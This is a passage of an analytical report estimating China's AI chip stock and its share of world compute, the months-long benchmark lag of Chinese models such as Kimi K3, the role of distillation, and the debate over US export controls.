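| Chinese-designed chips | 560 | 904 | 1,100 | Shipment figures, with less certain speeds |
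| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 395 | 460 | 570 | Sellers' accounts and market estimates |
| Smuggled chips | 290 | 660 | 1,600 | Known allegations, plus an allowance for undetected cases |
| Chips rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 | A few reported clusters and a lot of guesswork |
| Total | 1,845 | 3,050 | 5,070 | |

None of these is a direct count of working chips. The figure for lawful purchases comes closest, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. About 218,000 of the 460,000 is older stock, mainly A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before the October 2023 rule. The other 245,000 or so is mostly H20s.

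Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-designed total. Many of its 910Cs contain Taiwanese processor dies and Korean memory, so the 904,000 overstates what Chinese factories can make by themselves. Specific allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents of smuggled chips, and the rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected.

Rented capacity is the largest entry and the least certain. The four clusters in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan whose sizes newspapers have reported would add up to about 136,000 H100 equivalents, only 13% of the middle estimate. ChinaTalk adds other known projects, above all a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million, a range so wide that it suggests only the cloud companies know the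 real figure. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, since the chips in a training run mainly need to be close to each other, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in South-East Asia.

The total range is too wide, because the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 2.4 million to 4.3 million is more reasonable.

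ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on what China uses its chips for. It puts the minimum needed for training, chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds and surveillance at about 558,000 H100s. It then assumes that those are only 20% of the chips China has, which gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as ChinaTalk's supply estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% is a guess. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

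Some evidence supports a low figure. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025), a Federal Reserve note, cites Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle in March 2025. Local officials and companies had built data centres that fell short of industry standards or were too far from users. If the reports are right, a good part of China's computing capacity did little for its AI developers, who were short of chips at the time.

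Official Chinese totals provide another check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives 788 EFLOPS at 16 bits for June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of the year. If that is also at 16 bits, it is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s. That would fall between the table's totals of about 1.4 million for Chinese and lawfully imported chips and 2 million with smuggled chips included.

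### China's share of the world total

Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, and most of the disagreement comes from what they count.

- **About 5%:** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers owned at the end of 2025. It leaves out smuggled and rented chips.
- **About 10%:** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. It puts 72% in the United States.
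- **14%:** Haag's note gives the United States 74%, China 14% and the EU 4.8% of high-end capacity in July 2025.
- **About 15%:** This is the 3 million in the table divided by a world stock of about 20 million, and it includes rented chips.

American policymakers quote the Federal Reserve's 74% and 14% more than any other figures, but they come from a sample of AI supercomputers that covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity. Haag himself calls the Chinese data unreliable, and a later Federal Reserve note (2026) treats them as lower bounds. The 14% does not confirm the table's 15%, because the two estimates measure different things.

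Individual American companies now have computing power on the same scale as all of China. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million, compared with about 2 million for all the laboratories, internet companies and government offices inside China combined.

China's share of the world's AI computing power has probably fallen since the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output should add about 880,000 H100 equivalents, and licensed H200s added perhaps 80,000 in the quarter to October. That would bring the total inside China to about 3 million, before counting newly smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers. But Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million, more than the world's total stock a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's TPU shipments came to 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter, about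 as much as China had inside its borders at the end of 2025.

American companies also have much bigger individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. On paper, Horinger is still big enough for serious training. It could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days if it spent 40% of its time on useful arithmetic. But a developer also needs chips for hundreds of smaller experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between research and customers. China's shortage of computing power therefore probably limits any one training run less than it limits how many ideas its laboratories can try and how many users they can serve.

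### The lag on benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and fits them all together so that they predict the results as closely as possible:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method lets analysts compare models tested on different benchmarks, and it accounts for how hard each benchmark is without anyone choosing the weights by hand.

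By this measure, an American company has had the best model at all times since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) gives the most recent estimate for a leading Chinese model, a preliminary score of 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, calculated soon after its release on 16 July. That put it between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier.

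| Measure | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 months |
| ECI, scaling01's estimate | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines for each country | Best up to July 2026 | 6.1 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| US government tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |

The ECI estimate for K3 is less precise than its decimal places suggest, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that range covers nearly four months of progress.

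The government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI isn't a neutral party, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. But its estimate that DeepSeek trails by eight months is close to Epoch AI's long-run average. CAISI judged an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to be the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but still found it behind the leading American models.

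There is less evidence about Alibaba's Qwen. Scaling01 reports that Moonshot's K3 scored noticeably higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. On that index, then, Qwen was further behind American models in July than Moonshot was.

The gap varies even more by subject. K3 was close to the best American models at coding, and it tied with Claude Fable 5 for the lead on one test of writing fast code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also had K3 attack a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, TechInformed reports, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The later steps are harder, so the step counts understate how far behind K3 was.

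### Why the gap is easy to misread

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot released K3's scores on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested hacking or very long documents, and they included little advanced mathematics, areas where K3 turned out to be weak.

The Artificial Analysis index has a similar problem. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it, and scaling01 regards it as more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. Developers can also quickly improve models' performance on these tasks through reinforcement learning.

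Release dates can also mislead. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got it on 7 April, and the public got the similar Fable 5 on 9 June. Counting from February makes the American lead three and a half months longer than counting from June. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing and were holding back much larger models when K3 appeared. Later rankings fit this view, with K3 third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and the best open Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4, about twelfth in December.

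A lag measured in months can also shrink when the leading models start improving faster, even if the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or eight points on its capabilities index (ECI). At the leaders' earlier, slower rate of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would have been a lag of about seven months.

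Prices are an even worse guide. Customers pay by the token, and a model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many is 50% more expensive for the same task. Scaling01 notes that K3 needs more reasoning than its American rivals. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI found that the company's models lagged on cost as well as performance, despite their reputation for being cheap. A company may also charge little because it is accepting thin margins to win customers, or charge a lot because it has more demand than its chips can serve.

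### Distillation, foreign chips or Chinese research

Nobody can yet say how much of China's progress comes from chips, how much from distilled data and how much from better training methods. There may be no single answer, because each increases the effect of the others. Distilled data is useless to a developer with no chips to train on, and a better training method gets more out of both.

The contribution of foreign chips is the easiest to demonstrate. In the middle estimates above, they provide 70% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, even counting every Huawei chip as fully Chinese. Most of the leading Chinese models whose training hardware is known were trained on Nvidia chips. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 got fairly close to the frontier on Chinese chips alone, but it is still an exception.

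There is good evidence that distillation is happening but little evidence of its benefit. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the US think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. The US security agencies went much further in September, calling it the core of Chinese companies' strategy.

Helen Toner was more cautious in her Senate testimony of 22 April 2026. She said that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, were at least as important as distillation, and that Chinese researchers were "genuinely innovative". The illegitimate factors include ordinary theft. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of taking secrets that included details of the company's AI chips. Toner warned that policies aimed only at distillation could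 do more harm than good if they drew resources away from such threats. She testified before Anthropic made its September accusations, which attributed about nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba alone as the February accusations had to three companies together. The higher count makes a larger effect from distillation more plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

The analyst Scaling01 finds that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, even after adjusting for the index's upper limit. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could heavy training on the skills the index tests or the advantage of following someone who has shown what works. The comparison is also biased because Scaling01 chose the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

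K3 is also much weaker at hacking than its other scores would predict, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so there is less for a distiller to copy. But a developer that focused on coding and agents would produce a model with much the same profile.

The evidence for the strength of Chinese research is work that outsiders can inspect, such as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 and Chinese developers' work on sparse attention. China may also be keeping more of its talent. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The same report finds that US private spending exceeds China's by 23 to 1, but this comparison makes China look weaker than it is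 because it excludes government money. Haag cites research that Chinese local government funds put about $184 billion into nearly 10,000 AI companies over a decade.

Independent researchers could get better evidence by training small models with and without a published Chinese technique and measuring how much computing power it saves. Training records would also help, by showing which chips a company used. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by Tech Buzz China, shows how to compare leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder with technical papers and supply-chain data. Toner wants the FBI and intelligence agencies to look for emails and memos in which companies planned distillation campaigns. These documents could reveal what the engineers expected to gain.

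Two recent restrictions may also help show how much Chinese models have depended on distillation and how much on chips. Anthropic and OpenAI closed thousands of accounts in the summer and autumn of 2026, and renting large clusters abroad has required a US licence since November. If Chinese models fall behind mainly in the skills that distillers targeted, distillation was probably important. If their progress slows generally as rented clusters close, chips mattered more. The restrictions began within months of each other, so their effects will be hard to separate unless licences are commonly granted or distillers find new accounts.

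### Whether export controls hold China back

Supporters of the controls first cite how little computing power China produces. Matt Pottinger testified that chips are China's central bottleneck, which fits estimates that put Huawei's 2026 production of computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects a share of about 1% in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times that amount in smuggled memory, the share would be about 11%.

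The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. These sales would have roughly doubled the total in the table above. CFR overstates Huawei's lag when it says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's.

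Chinese companies, including MiniMax and Huawei, acknowledge the shortage too.

Opponents of the controls can fairly ask why Chinese models are only a few months behind if the controls work so well. This is partly because the controls came late and had gaps. Chinese companies had time to stock up on chips and memory before sales stopped, and smuggled and rented chips make up more than half of the table's total. Supporters see this as a reason for better enforcement. They add that benchmarks test one copy of a model at a time, so they don't show how many copies a country has the computing power to run.

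Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the best-known critic of the controls, has long argued that they hand the Chinese market to local competitors. Roger Dassen of ASML makes a similar case about chipmaking machines. There is evidence for their view. The share of equipment that Chinese factories buy from domestic suppliers more than tripled in three years. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power after Washington restricted the H20. DeepSeek and MiniMax now write software for Ascend that they might never have written if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. In *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Hugging Face sees the start of an AI industry centred on China, with efficient open models and Chinese chips developing together.

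In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The shortages of 2026 make that hard to believe. Liao argues more convincingly in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that China doesn't need to match Nvidia chip for chip if it can join enough weaker chips into large, well-organised systems. Huawei has shown that this works, but it requires more of the processor dies and memory that China is short of.

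The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that American chip sales to China wouldn't hold Huawei back, because Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the market anyway and the Chinese government can reserve customers for it whatever the US government allows. China's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports the point about reserving customers. IFP also argues that making chips for China uses scarce factory capacity and memory that would otherwise go to American customers, and cites the 250,000 H200s already made for China as an example.

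For the next year or two, supporters of the controls have the stronger argument. If Chinese companies had been free to buy a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have got 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than two and a half times everything Huawei expects to make. The controls could not have helped Huawei enough to make up for that. But Beijing might not have let Chinese companies buy so many. It has left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, so easing the rules on that chip would change little for now. The controls on memory, chipmaking machines, Blackwells and large rentals probably have more effect.

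The critics' argument is stronger over the long run, because extra customers and revenue take years to produce better chips. Epoch AI still doesn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. It expects China's memory shortage to ease, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times by 2028. Nobody has a comparable forecast for a world without controls, so it is unknown how much the controls speed up China's chip development.

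The two sides also differ over which years matter. Scaling01 reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every four months, and expects models that can do months or years of human work within two or three years. Someone who believes that will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 in exchange for less Chinese computing power in 2027. Those who expect slower change and decades of competition have more reason to worry about what Chinese companies are learning to make because of the controls.
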